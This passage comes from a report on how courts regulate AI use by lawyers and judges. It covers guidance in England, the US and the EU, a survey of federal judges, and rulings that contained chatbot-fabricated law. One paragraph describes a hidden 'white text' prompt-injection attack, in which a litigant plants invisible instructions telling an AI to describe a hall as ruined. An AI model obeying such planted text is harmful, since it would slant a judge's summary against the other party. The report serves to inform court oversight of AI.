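For legal arguments, Florida's approach is better than a disclosure rule because it focuses on whether citations are accurate and applies equally to a lawyer who copied a bad one from an old brief. It probably adds little to Rule 11, but it also adds little burden. The case for disclosure is much stronger for evidence, where checking citations would not reveal the harm.

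Courts can also require declarations from people who have already submitted a bad filing. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required the lawyers' firm to certify its filings for two years. According to a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a Delaware magistrate ordered a self-represented plaintiff to certify any future use of generative AI, but imposed no sanction. Such orders burden only people a judge has reason to check, but they cannot prevent the first bad filing.

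Black's argument is hardest to apply to self-represented litigants. They have no professional training and answer to no regulator, and many can't afford the databases that lawyers use for checking. For some, a chatbot is the only legal help available. The Civil Justice Council thought that a declaration might at least alert the judge, but recognised that litigants might ignore the requirement. Its final report called for urgent work on guidance for them. Legal Futures reports that Birss has separately suggested a strict page limit for outlining a claim, to help judges who are struggling with the volume of AI-drafted documents. A limit would leave judges with fewer citations to check, though it would not make those citations more accurate.

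## How courts allow judges to use language models

Courts have been giving AI tools to judges while punishing lawyers for misusing them. The two policies are consistent because both make whoever signs a document responsible for checking it. But a judge's errors are subject to fewer outside checks than a lawyer's, so it matters a lot which tools judges may use, for which tasks, and at what point in their work on a case.

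### The rules in England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official computer system since April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026). The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) introduced it as a private tool in guidance issued that month. The first guidance, issued in December 2023, dealt with public chatbots.

In its current guidance, dated October 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to check AI output and read the underlying documents. It also warns them about "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see. In the decorator's claim for £2,400, the homeowner could add a line of white text to a document, instructing any AI to describe the hall as ruined. The judge wouldn't see the line but might get a slanted summary. A judge who read the file would still miss the line, but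 would notice that the photographs show only some peeling paint.

The position statement of 9 October 2026 is mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose AI tools and organise training and pilots, but its rule that a judge must review, verify and approve each AI output applies to every judge. Taken literally, the rule requires the same three steps for a reworded sentence as for a summary of 400 pages. Rose reports that the pilots behind the statement tested how much human checking was necessary, so the judiciary may well have the evidence for a more graduated rule. A single rule is easier to remember, but busy judges will probably apply it unevenly. It would help them to know where a quick look was enough in the pilots.

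The statement also limits judges to approved tools. In April 2026, Sir Colin Birss had still said the choice was up to each judge, who should use only a system they were sure was secure (*Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI (2026)*). Few judges can assess whether software is secure, so it makes sense for specialists to do it once for everyone.

An approved tool must meet three technical conditions:

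- **UK data residency.** The supplier keeps the data in the United Kingdom.
- **Enterprise data protection.** The supplier handles the court's files under business terms, which normally stop it from training its models on them.
- **No web access.** The tool cannot send search terms taken from a confidential file to outside websites, or bring unreliable web pages into its answers.

Under the third condition, an approved tool cannot search, so it has to state the law from memory unless the court connects it to a legal database. Models make many more legal errors when working from memory, so an approved tool is much better suited to working on documents the judge gives it than to finding law. This fits the October 2025 guidance, which still doesn't recommend AI for legal research.

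A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses new products and new uses before they can go ahead. Scottish Legal News reports that the group considers legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues, but does not mention it monitoring whether judges check the output properly. The group can stop an unsafe tool, but it might not learn that a judge had approved a safe tool's summary without reading the file.

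### What English judges use the tools for

By April 2026, English judges had two systems that the judiciary considered secure: a protected version of Copilot, available to all of them, and a system that the courts service and the Ministry of Justice had developed. Leadership judges, who manage courts as well as hearing cases, have a fuller version of Copilot that can also search their emails and files. The Judicial Office bought 300 licences for this version in July 2025, according to *Courts*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Sackman, 2025). In a later answer, Sackman said that judges' use of Copilot had undergone a data protection assessment.

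Birss uses Copilot to look for internal inconsistencies in a judgment after he has finished writing it, then decides whether to change anything. He doesn't always agree with the output, but has clarified the wording of some drafts as a result. If Copilot flags different dates for a contract in paragraphs 12 and 40, he can resolve the discrepancy by reading those paragraphs and the contract.

Judges also use AI to anonymise judgments, especially in family cases. The judge writes the full judgment first, and the tool suggests what to remove. Some judges have found that it flags details that could identify a family only in combination. For example, a neighbour might recognise a family from a child's school, a parent's unusual job and the date of an accident taken together.

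In both examples, the judge has already decided the case, so a bad suggestion can't influence the outcome unless the judge reconsiders the reasoning. Judge Padilla in Cartagena said he had also used ChatGPT after reaching his decision. A judge who asks for a summary before reading the file takes a bigger risk, because the summary affects what the judge looks for in it.

In September 2025, a judge of the First-tier Tribunal's tax chamber became the first English judge to confirm using Copilot in a reported decision. The judge disclosed that Copilot had summarised the parties' documents. According to Sargeant, the judge did all the evaluation personally. English judges do not generally have to disclose such preparatory work, so nobody knows how many others have done the same.

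The judiciary's pilots have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work. The courts service's April 2026 plan, summarised in HMCTS (2026), adds AI search. These are supposed to be lower-risk uses, but a judge can check some of the results much more easily than others.

| Task | What the judge can check it against | An error that is easy to miss |
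|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | The recording | A missing "not" |
| Anonymising a judgment | The full judgment | Details that identify someone only in combination |
| Building a chronology | The dated documents | An event left out |
| Summarising a file | The whole file | An argument or document left out |
| Finding inconsistencies in a finished judgment | The passages concerned | An inconsistency the tool did not flag |

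Of the uses on this list, summaries are the hardest to check, but they could also save the most reading. Outsiders know little about how well the pilots went. Sargeant found 45 AI tools in use or development across the British justice system, and only a small minority had a public evaluation. Those evaluations relied heavily on users' reports of how much time they saved and whether they liked the output, and none examined whether human oversight worked.

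The government wants to go further in criminal cases. In June 2026 it announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which would analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial, as Scottish Legal News reported. Nobody had built them yet. The Ministry of Justice promised to test them in "highly controlled environments", and the head of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for a thorough evaluation, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026). If these assistants do legal research, the judiciary will have to revise its advice against using AI for that purpose or explain why this tool is different, for example because it is connected to a good database.

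### From request to signature in an asylum appeal

Immigration judges use AI for more of the work on a decision. They have been trained to use a restricted version of Copilot and have official approval to prepare hearings and write decisions with it. They are also under heavy pressure, with a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the figure a year earlier. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes the training materials in enough detail to show how a draft decision moves through the system.

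Suppose a man appeals against the refusal of his asylum claim. He says the police in his country detained him in March and again in June. The bundle, the file of documents for the hearing, has 400 pages. A doctor's letter on page 310 supports his account of the June detention.

1. **The judge requests an outline.** Copilot produces an index of the evidence, a summary of each side's case and a timeline.
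2. **Copilot lists the disputed issues.** These might be whether the detentions took place and whether the man would be in danger if he returned.
3. **The list goes into a decision template.** The tool can also generate summaries on matters such as the background, the witness statements and the arguments.
4. **The judge holds the hearing** and listens to the man and to the government's representative.
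5. **The judge decides whom to believe, and why.** The instructions forbid using AI for this analysis. The judge can dictate the reasons and have the tool transcribe them.
6. **Copilot checks for gaps.** It compares the decision with the summaries of the evidence and arguments, and comments on anything the judge has not addressed.
7. **The judge approves and issues the decision**, which is due within two weeks of the hearing. The judge is solely responsible for it.

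Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, said in a training video that the preparation is already done, so judges arrive at the hearing with a good grasp of the issues. This is a benefit if the judge would otherwise have had only an hour with a 400-page file.

The distinction between preparation and analysis is weak, because choosing which issues are in dispute is already a step in analysing a case. If the timeline leaves out the June detention, the template may have no place for it, and the judge may not ask about it at the hearing. The gap check in step 6 could miss it too, because it compares the decision only with the summaries. If the summaries omit the doctor's letter on page 310, the check can't show that the decision omits it as well. The check can catch an argument that the judge forgot, but the judge would have to read the bundle to find one that the summaries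 left out.

HM Courts and Tribunals Service says the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and does not contribute to analysing or balancing evidence. This may be true of step 5, but listing disputed issues for a template is more than transcription. Barristers and AI experts quoted in the same report warned that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring before courts deploy them widely.

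The arrangement falls between consultation and approving a draft, because the model writes the outline and the judge writes the reasons. A judge could make it safer by reading the main documents and listing the disputed issues before opening Copilot's outline. If the outline differed from the list, the judge would know which issues to check. This would take up some of the time saved, but it would be much quicker than preparing the outline from scratch.

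### The American federal courts

The federal courts in the United States have interim guidance on AI, which is advisory and unpublished. An AI task force of judges, court managers and technical staff wrote it, and it went to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July 2025. Its contents became known through a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 21 October, after two federal judges had acknowledged that AI was involved in faulty court documents.

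The letter, from the director of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), sets out guidance that cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that they review and independently verify everything an AI produces, and that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. It also reminds them that they are accountable for work done with AI, as is anyone who approves its use.

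Judges should use "extreme caution" with AI on novel legal questions, because verification works best when there is an answer to look up. If a model gives six years as the time limit for a contract claim, a clerk can check the statute. But when no court has decided the point, the clerk can confirm that every case the model cites is real and still not know whether its conclusion is right.

The guidance also encourages each court to define the tasks for which it permits locally approved tools. This lets courts experiment, but leaves judges in some districts with very few tools. In a December 2025 survey, one judge wrote that the approved AI tools "are basically nil".

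After a meeting of the Judicial Conference in September 2026, the task force's chair, the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, said that its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the 2025 guidance. More should follow within a year. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026) relays this account in Ukrainian from Reuters.

Most of the current uses Thomas described were clerical. The Ninth Circuit uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49% of its appeals in the previous year, often in handwriting. The Ninth, Fifth and Sixth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural rules. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, stressed that the program flags defects but does not reject appeals. The clerk's office then tells the litigant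 to file again.

Sutton's distinction is useful, though a false alarm still takes up a litigant's time, and some litigants will give up. The handwriting tool may be riskier than it seems. If it turns "did not consent" into "did consent", a judge who reads only the typed version will misunderstand the case. Comparing the key passages with the handwritten original would take little time.

The judiciary has also tried, with less success, to write binding rules about AI, but these concern the evidence litigants present rather than judges' own use of AI. In August 2025 the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would let judges regulate opinions generated by machine learning when no expert testifies about them. A committee was separately considering whether deepfakes require new rules on proving that evidence is genuine. As of October 2025, the committees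 for civil, criminal, appellate and bankruptcy procedure had no AI proposals before them.

Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the rulemaking has drawn objections about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI, and that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the rules were adopted, judges' own use of AI would still depend on the interim guidance and on what each court or judge decides.

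### State courts

Some state courts, where most American judges work, have gone further. California's Rule 10.430 required every court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. The policy must prohibit entering confidential information into public systems and require reasonable steps to verify the output. It must also require disclosure when a work provided to the public consists entirely of AI output. This disclosure requirement is narrow, because it no longer applies once someone rewrites one paragraph of an AI-generated notice.

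California's mandatory policies cover court staff in all their work, but they cover judges only in tasks other than deciding cases. For deciding cases, a separate standard recommends similar precautions without requiring them. The rules are therefore stricter for a court's newsletters and job advertisements than for its judges' rulings. The reason is probably respect for judicial independence, but the result is odd for people with cases before the court.

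New York's interim policy of October 2025 allows judges and staff to use only AI products that the court system has approved, and requires them to take training first. This resembles the English approach, although New York adopted it a year earlier.

The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises state judges and administrators, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: minimal, moderate, high and unacceptable. On such a scale, correcting the spelling in an email would be near the bottom, summarising evidence for a judge would be much higher, and letting a model decide who goes to prison would be unacceptable. The same tool can appear at several levels, because the risk depends mostly on the task. A scale lets courts match the amount of checking to the possible harm, unlike the English rule for "every AI output".

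| | England and Wales | US federal courts | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Guidance of 2025 and position statement of 2026 | Unpublished interim guidance of 2025 | Court rule, plus a standard for judges deciding cases |
| Tools | Approved tools only | Each court may approve its own | Each court sets a policy |
| Checking | The judge must review, verify and approve every output | Independent verification recommended | Reasonable steps to verify; advisory for judges deciding cases |
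| Telling the parties | Not generally required | Judges should consider it | Required if a public work is entirely AI output; advisory for judges deciding cases |

### What federal judges report doing

The best evidence of how American judges use AI is a December 2025 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey went to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, trial and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Over 60% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

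Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. The English advice, by contrast, accepts summaries and discourages research. But the American judges mostly had a different kind of tool in mind, since Westlaw's AI research products were the most widely used, at 38.4%, ahead of ChatGPT at 28.6%. A judge who uses Westlaw can open the cited case immediately, but still has to read it.

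Few judges reported using AI for the most sensitive work. Only 1.8% used it to draft orders, opinions or other case documents, and 4.5% used it to "inform decisions". Another 1.8% (two judges) ticked "make decisions". Taken literally, that would breach the interim guidance, but the judges were not asked what they meant and could have ticked the wrong box.

Some of the judges' answers also contradict each other. In one question, 38.4% said they had never used any of the listed tools at work, but in another, 51% said they did not use AI in their work. Fifteen judges said both that they used a listed tool and that they did not use AI, including three who used one every week. Some may have regarded Westlaw's features as ordinary research. The survey did not define AI, and one judge asked whether text prediction counted.

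### What the response rate does to the figures

Only 112 of the 502 sampled judges (22.3%) replied. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for a question on which judges split evenly. That margin accounts for chance in which judges were sampled, but not for any differences between the judges who replied and those who didn't.

Of the judges who replied, 69 had used AI at work, including 25 who used it at least weekly. The table shows what the figures for all 502 judges would be if none of those who didn't reply used AI, and if all of them did.

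| | Judges who replied | If no other judge did | If every other judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used AI for judicial work | 62% | 14% | 91% |
| Used it weekly or daily | 22% | 5% | 83% |

Neither extreme is believable, but the true figure could be well outside the 9-point margin, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. Judges who like AI may have been keener to answer a survey about it. But the survey went out weeks after the two judges' mistakes became national news, which could have discouraged judges who use AI from replying, even though the researchers promised confidentiality. Four judges replied by email just to say that they did not use AI, so at least some non-users cared enough to respond.

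The mix of courts matters less. Replies came from 33.7% of the bankruptcy judges asked but only 11.8% of the appeals judges, or six people. Weighting the replies to match the actual number of each kind of judge gives about 63% for any use and 22% for weekly or daily use, almost the same as the unweighted figures. Six replies are far too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts alone.

The survey is therefore good evidence that some federal judges use AI regularly and others avoid it, but much weaker evidence that most use it. It is also a year old. A court system could get a better figure by counting log-ins to its approved tools, though this would miss judges who use ChatGPT at home.

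### Rules inside chambers

Each judge's office, or chambers, has its own rules for clerks and assistants. A third of the judges permitted or encouraged AI, 17.6% discouraged it, 20.4% formally prohibited it and 24.1% had no official policy. These categories overlap. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, while another who "permitted and encouraged" it banned using it to generate the content of orders and opinions.

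Some judges strictly enforce verification. In one chambers, clerks can use AI as a research aid, but citing an invented case is "a terminable offense". Another judge doesn't mind whether an argument comes from AI, a book or another person, as long as it is correct. This standard is sensible, but it works only if someone checks the argument.

The judges' comments give reasons for checking more than citations. One clerk finished a memo, then out of curiosity asked an AI to write its own version, and 10 of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. A judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified, an error that a citation check would not catch.

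Of the judges surveyed, 45.5% said their court administration had not provided any training on AI, and 15.7% were not sure. Most of those who had the chance to attend training did.

Several judges did not know whether their staff used AI. Judges reported AI use for legal research by others in chambers at a rate of 39.8%, higher than the rate for their own use. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's use than to overestimate it. A judge who doesn't know that a clerk's memo came from a model may give it only the light check that a trusted clerk's work usually gets. The English guidance tells judges to discuss AI with their staff. This matters because judges can hardly verify AI output without first knowing which documents contain it.

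## Fabricated law in judges' own orders

On 23 July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings in which lawyers had found invented material. Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey later explained that people working in their chambers had used chatbots. Both judges had a review process, but said that an unreviewed draft had been issued by mistake.

### How a chatbot's errors became a court order

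Wingate was hearing a challenge to House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations had sued in June 2025, arguing that the law was too vague and violated free speech. They asked for a temporary restraining order, which would block the law until the court could hold a fuller hearing.

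A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI tool that searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds, to help draft the order. In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) wrote that the clerk had used it "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket, the court's record of the case. Drafts in his chambers normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but this one did not. On 20 July somebody posted an early draft, and it took effect as an order of the court. Wingate did not say who posted it or whether he had read it.

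*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) and *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) list the errors in the order. A reviewer could have caught each one by checking an easily obtained document.

| What was in the order | Where a reviewer could have checked |
|---|---|
| 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, and two officials wrongly listed as defendants | The plaintiffs' complaint |
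| Four phrases attributed to House Bill 1193, including "critical race theory" | The text of the law |
| A claim that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes | The evidence in the case |
| Declarations by four people who do not appear in the record | The docket |
| *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist | A legal database |

Most of these errors are about the lawsuit itself, probably because the clerk had asked Perplexity to summarise the docket. Looking up every case in a database would have exposed *Cousins* but not the false parties and declarations.

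The errors also mattered to the decision. The plaintiffs mainly argued that the law was vague, so its exact wording was central. FindLaw pointed out that the false quotations made it look as if the legislature had targeted particular ideas by name. A judge may grant an emergency order only to prevent imminent harm, and the cancelled programmes looked like evidence that the harm had already begun.

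### The replacement order

Mississippi's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. Wingate granted their motion the next day and replaced the order. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that the new version carried a filing stamp of 20 July, although he had signed it on 22 July. The replacement still cited *Cousins*. Robinson reports that the news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned that citation before the end of the month, but the citation stayed in.

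The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and explain what had happened. An appeal was likely, and the state's lawyers wanted the appeals court to have a complete record, News From The States reported. On 1 August Wingate refused, writing that "no further explanation is warranted". He relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights, and noted that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order.

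In his October letter, Wingate said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in "core legal reasoning". This distinction is hard to accept because the information included the wording of the challenged law and the evidence of harm, and a judge's reasoning starts from both.

His better reason for removing the original was his worry that other litigants, especially those without lawyers, would cite it. Invented cases do spread this way, as when Westlaw and Lexis imported one in 2023. But a first-page notice that the court had withdrawn the order would have removed most of that risk, and people could still have seen what the court had done.

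### The Neals opinion and the Senate inquiry

Neals's opinion was in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. He had prohibited generative AI for legal research and drafting, but had told his staff only verbally. Neals (2025) wrote in a letter that a law school intern used ChatGPT for research anyway and didn't mention it. An early draft went onto the docket on 30 June and stayed there for three weeks, until the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court.

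Grassley (2025) summarised their complaint in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. It also quoted words that did not appear in the cases it cited, and reported that courts had let lawsuits go ahead when those courts had dismissed them. The misreported outcomes all favoured the investors, because they made it seem more common for courts to let a case like theirs continue.

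Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter and issued a new one in August. In a footnote, he acknowledged that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but did not mention ChatGPT.

Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. He asked which AI tools their staff had used, what human checks had failed and why the original rulings were no longer public. In the letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) also pointed out that a month earlier, in another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how citations to non-existent authorities got into a brief.

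The judges answered two weeks later, in unsworn letters to the director of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts. Both letters describe an early draft that "should have never been docketed". They share whole sentences, so they are not fully independent accounts of what went wrong.

Wingate said the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight", the posting of a draft that had skipped the final review. That may well explain the original order, but not the replacement, which still included *Cousins* even though his chambers knew by then that the draft was unreliable. Either nobody looked up the cases in the corrected order or somebody did it badly. His letter does not mention *Cousins*.

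The judge now requires a second law clerk to review every draft before it reaches him, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case from Westlaw. This is a good way to catch invented cases, since Westlaw would have no copy to print. Invented parties or declarations could still go unnoticed unless the second clerk also checks the court file.

Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. The stronger review is likely to matter more, because the intern had already ignored two bans, the judge's and the law school's. Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", which is odd because he had prohibited what the intern did.

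Grassley praised both judges for admitting the mistakes and called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. A year later, the federal courts were still using interim guidance.

### The Fifth Circuit's decision

Wingate had meanwhile replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court reaches a final decision. He granted it on 18 August 2025 after a hearing, according to the Mississippi Center for Justice's *Federal Court Extends Order Blocking Mississippi’s Anti-DEI Law, House Bill 1193* (2025). The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas.

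Three appeals judges heard the case on 31 August 2026. One of them asked whether the court could be confident that invented citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Rob McDuff, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, conceded that the errors were serious but replied that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

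McDuff's reply has some support, because Wingate sided with the plaintiffs again a month later, after hearing both sides argue. But he had already ruled for them once, so the later decision is weak evidence of what he would have done in July with an accurate draft.

On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the court vacated (cancelled) the injunction and told the district's chief judge to assign the case to another judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, although the plaintiffs can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear it.

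Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion. In passages quoted by Arrington, he called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and accused Wingate of "issuing sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". The decision also rested on the majority's finding that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. The court was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached the original order to a later motion, because Wingate had taken it off the public docket.

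Smith also suggested that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". The misread precedents might support that accusation, but the fabrications don't, because a judge with an agenda gains nothing by naming 11 plaintiffs who never sued. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined the whole opinion, while the third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the court's orders.

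The Fifth Circuit rarely takes a case away from a judge. It has two tests for doing so: roughly, whether the judge would have trouble putting earlier views aside, and whether an outside observer would doubt the judge's impartiality. The panel found that Wingate's case met both. Reassignment is therefore meant to protect the parties and public confidence, not to punish the judge, though most judges would still feel punished by this opinion.

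### A lawyer's draft in Georgia and a stray line in Argentina

False law can also enter a ruling through the lawyers, because American trial judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial court signed an order from the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, that denied the wife's request to reopen the divorce. The order relied on two cases that do not exist.

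The wife pointed this out when she appealed. Lynch responded with a brief that contained more false citations. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected that AI had produced the false citations. In June 2025 it vacated the order and fined Lynch $2,500, but it did not penalise the trial judge.

Lynch had the first duty to check the cases, but the trial court could have looked up both in a few minutes. Signing a lawyer's proposed order is much like approving a model's draft, but the lawyer also wants one side to win. A judge who trusts the draft because it came from a lawyer may be relying on a chatbot without knowing it.

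In the Argentine case, which did not involve false citations, a judge in the Patagonian town of Esquel convicted a man of robbery. A sentence in the middle of the written judgment, evidently from a chatbot, described point IV as now re-edited, without citations and "ready to copy and paste". In October 2025 the local criminal appeal court annulled the conviction, ordered a new trial before a different judge and referred the matter to the province's highest court.

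A citation check would not have helped in Esquel, because the chatbot had removed the citations. The appeal judges objected that the judge seemed to have delegated part of the reasoning to a machine, leaving the defendant unable to know why the court had convicted him. Colombia's Constitutional Court let Judge Padilla's judgment stand because it accepted that he had reached his decision before he opened ChatGPT. The stray line in Esquel suggested that the judge there had not, and people saw it only because he had not reread his text carefully. If he had deleted it, the conviction might well have survived on the same reasoning.

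### What happens to the judge

| Ruling | Who found the problem | What happened to the ruling | What happened to the people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate's restraining order | The state's lawyers, then Mississippi Today | Wingate replaced it; the Fifth Circuit vacated the later injunction | Wingate lost the case to another judge and took unspecified action over the clerk |
| Neals's opinion | The defendants' lawyers | Neals withdrew and rewrote it | Neals took unspecified action over the intern |
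| *Shahid v. Esaam* | The wife, on appeal | The appeals court vacated it | The lawyer paid a fine; the judge faced no penalty |
| The Esquel conviction | The appeal court | The appeal court annulled it and ordered a new trial | The appeal court referred the matter to the province's highest court |

Lawyers usually face harsher penalties than judges for the same mistake. The Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian*. Eight months later, it found false parties, evidence and law in Wingate's order but imposed no fine. Grassley argued that federal judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because judges' rulings bind people. Wingate's order stopped a state from enforcing its law, whereas a false citation in a brief can only help persuade a judge.

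The usual reply is that judges must be free to rule without fear of punishment. Federal judges serve for life, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. If politicians or senior judges could fine a judge for errors in an order, they could also fine a judge whose rulings they disliked. This worry is realistic in Wingate's case, because the law in dispute divides the political parties and the appeals court accused him of having an agenda. Defenders of the present system can also argue that an appeal repairs the harm to the losing side, which a fine would not do.

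But an appeal is slow and costs money. Fifteen months passed between Wingate's restraining order and the Fifth Circuit's decision, and parties usually can't appeal a temporary restraining order. The wife in Georgia had to go to a higher court over two fabricated cases that a clerk could have looked up. An appeal also doesn't explain how the false material got into an order, and the public learned about the use of Perplexity because a senator asked.

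Some milder options threaten judicial independence less than a fine. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge with the judges who run that circuit, who can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning the judge new cases. They must dismiss complaints that only dispute a ruling, but a complaint that a judge let an unreviewed draft take effect ought to qualify, because that looks more like neglect than a disputed ruling. A judge who withdraws an order could also be required to keep the original on the docket, marked as withdrawn, and say in the new version what went wrong, which is less than the magistrate judge in Wingate's district asked of a lawyer.

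Nobody knows how many other rulings contain this kind of error. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts told the Senate that it does not systematically track even how judges respond to AI errors in lawyers' filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) predicts that some judges who delegate heavily to clerks will not add the necessary checks. It advises litigants to check any ruling against them for invented law, since checking costs less than an appeal.

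That is sensible advice for a party with a lawyer and a database subscription, and such checking exposed the errors in Mississippi, New Jersey and Georgia. It helps self-represented litigants much less, since they may assume that a judge's citations are real. The winning side could check too, but it has little reason to report invented law that helped it win.

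## Laws that reserve the decision for a human

When Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT, the only rules against it were the judge's verbal ban and the law school's ban. Some governments and court authorities have made firmer rules for courts, judges, lawyers or the companies that supply them. Nearly all of these rules leave the decision to a human, but they differ a lot on what that person must do besides sign it.

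### Which court tools the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 8(a) of that annex covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The Act includes these systems because of the risk of "potential biases, errors and opacity", according to the introductory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*. The listing also covers arbitration and mediation if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

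The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements. Its clearest statement about human judges is in *Recital 61*, which says "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals help courts interpret a law and create no duties by themselves. No article of the Act forbids outright that a court let a machine decide a case.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. The provider, usually the company that built the system, judges whether it qualifies and must document its reasoning. The amendments of July 2026 left both the exemption and the duty to document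 in place, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

The European Commission has published examples of how it would classify court tools.

| Tool | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments in small claims | Yes | It is too close to the decision for any exception |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | Yes | It influences the decision |
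| Recommends whether a case is admissible | Yes | It makes a substantive assessment, even if court staff review it later |
| Searches case law by keyword | No | It is a search engine |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | No | It organises material without evaluating it |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft missed | No | It improves work the judge has already done |

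The admissibility example shows that a provider can't escape the high-risk duties by promising that a person will check the output. A provider also can't escape them by splitting a tool into parts that look harmless. The Commission describes a system that extracts facts from repetitive claims, finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision. Extracting facts might be exempt on its own as preparation, but the Commission assesses the combined system, which is high-risk.

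The chronology example is less convincing, because a timeline that leaves out a key event could change the result. The English tribunals' asylum tool also lists disputed issues and summarises arguments. It would probably count as high-risk if an EU court used it, because the Commission distinguishes selecting the key arguments from transcribing them.

### What human oversight requires, and from when

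Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The article also specifically requires the design to help the overseer stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For a court tool, that organisation would normally be the court. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, but each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

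These articles give a judge the means to reject a draft, but they can't make her use them. Bruce Buchanan's test in 1976 was whether a manager was able and willing to override a program. Article 14 deals thoroughly with the ability to override a system but much less with the willingness to do so.

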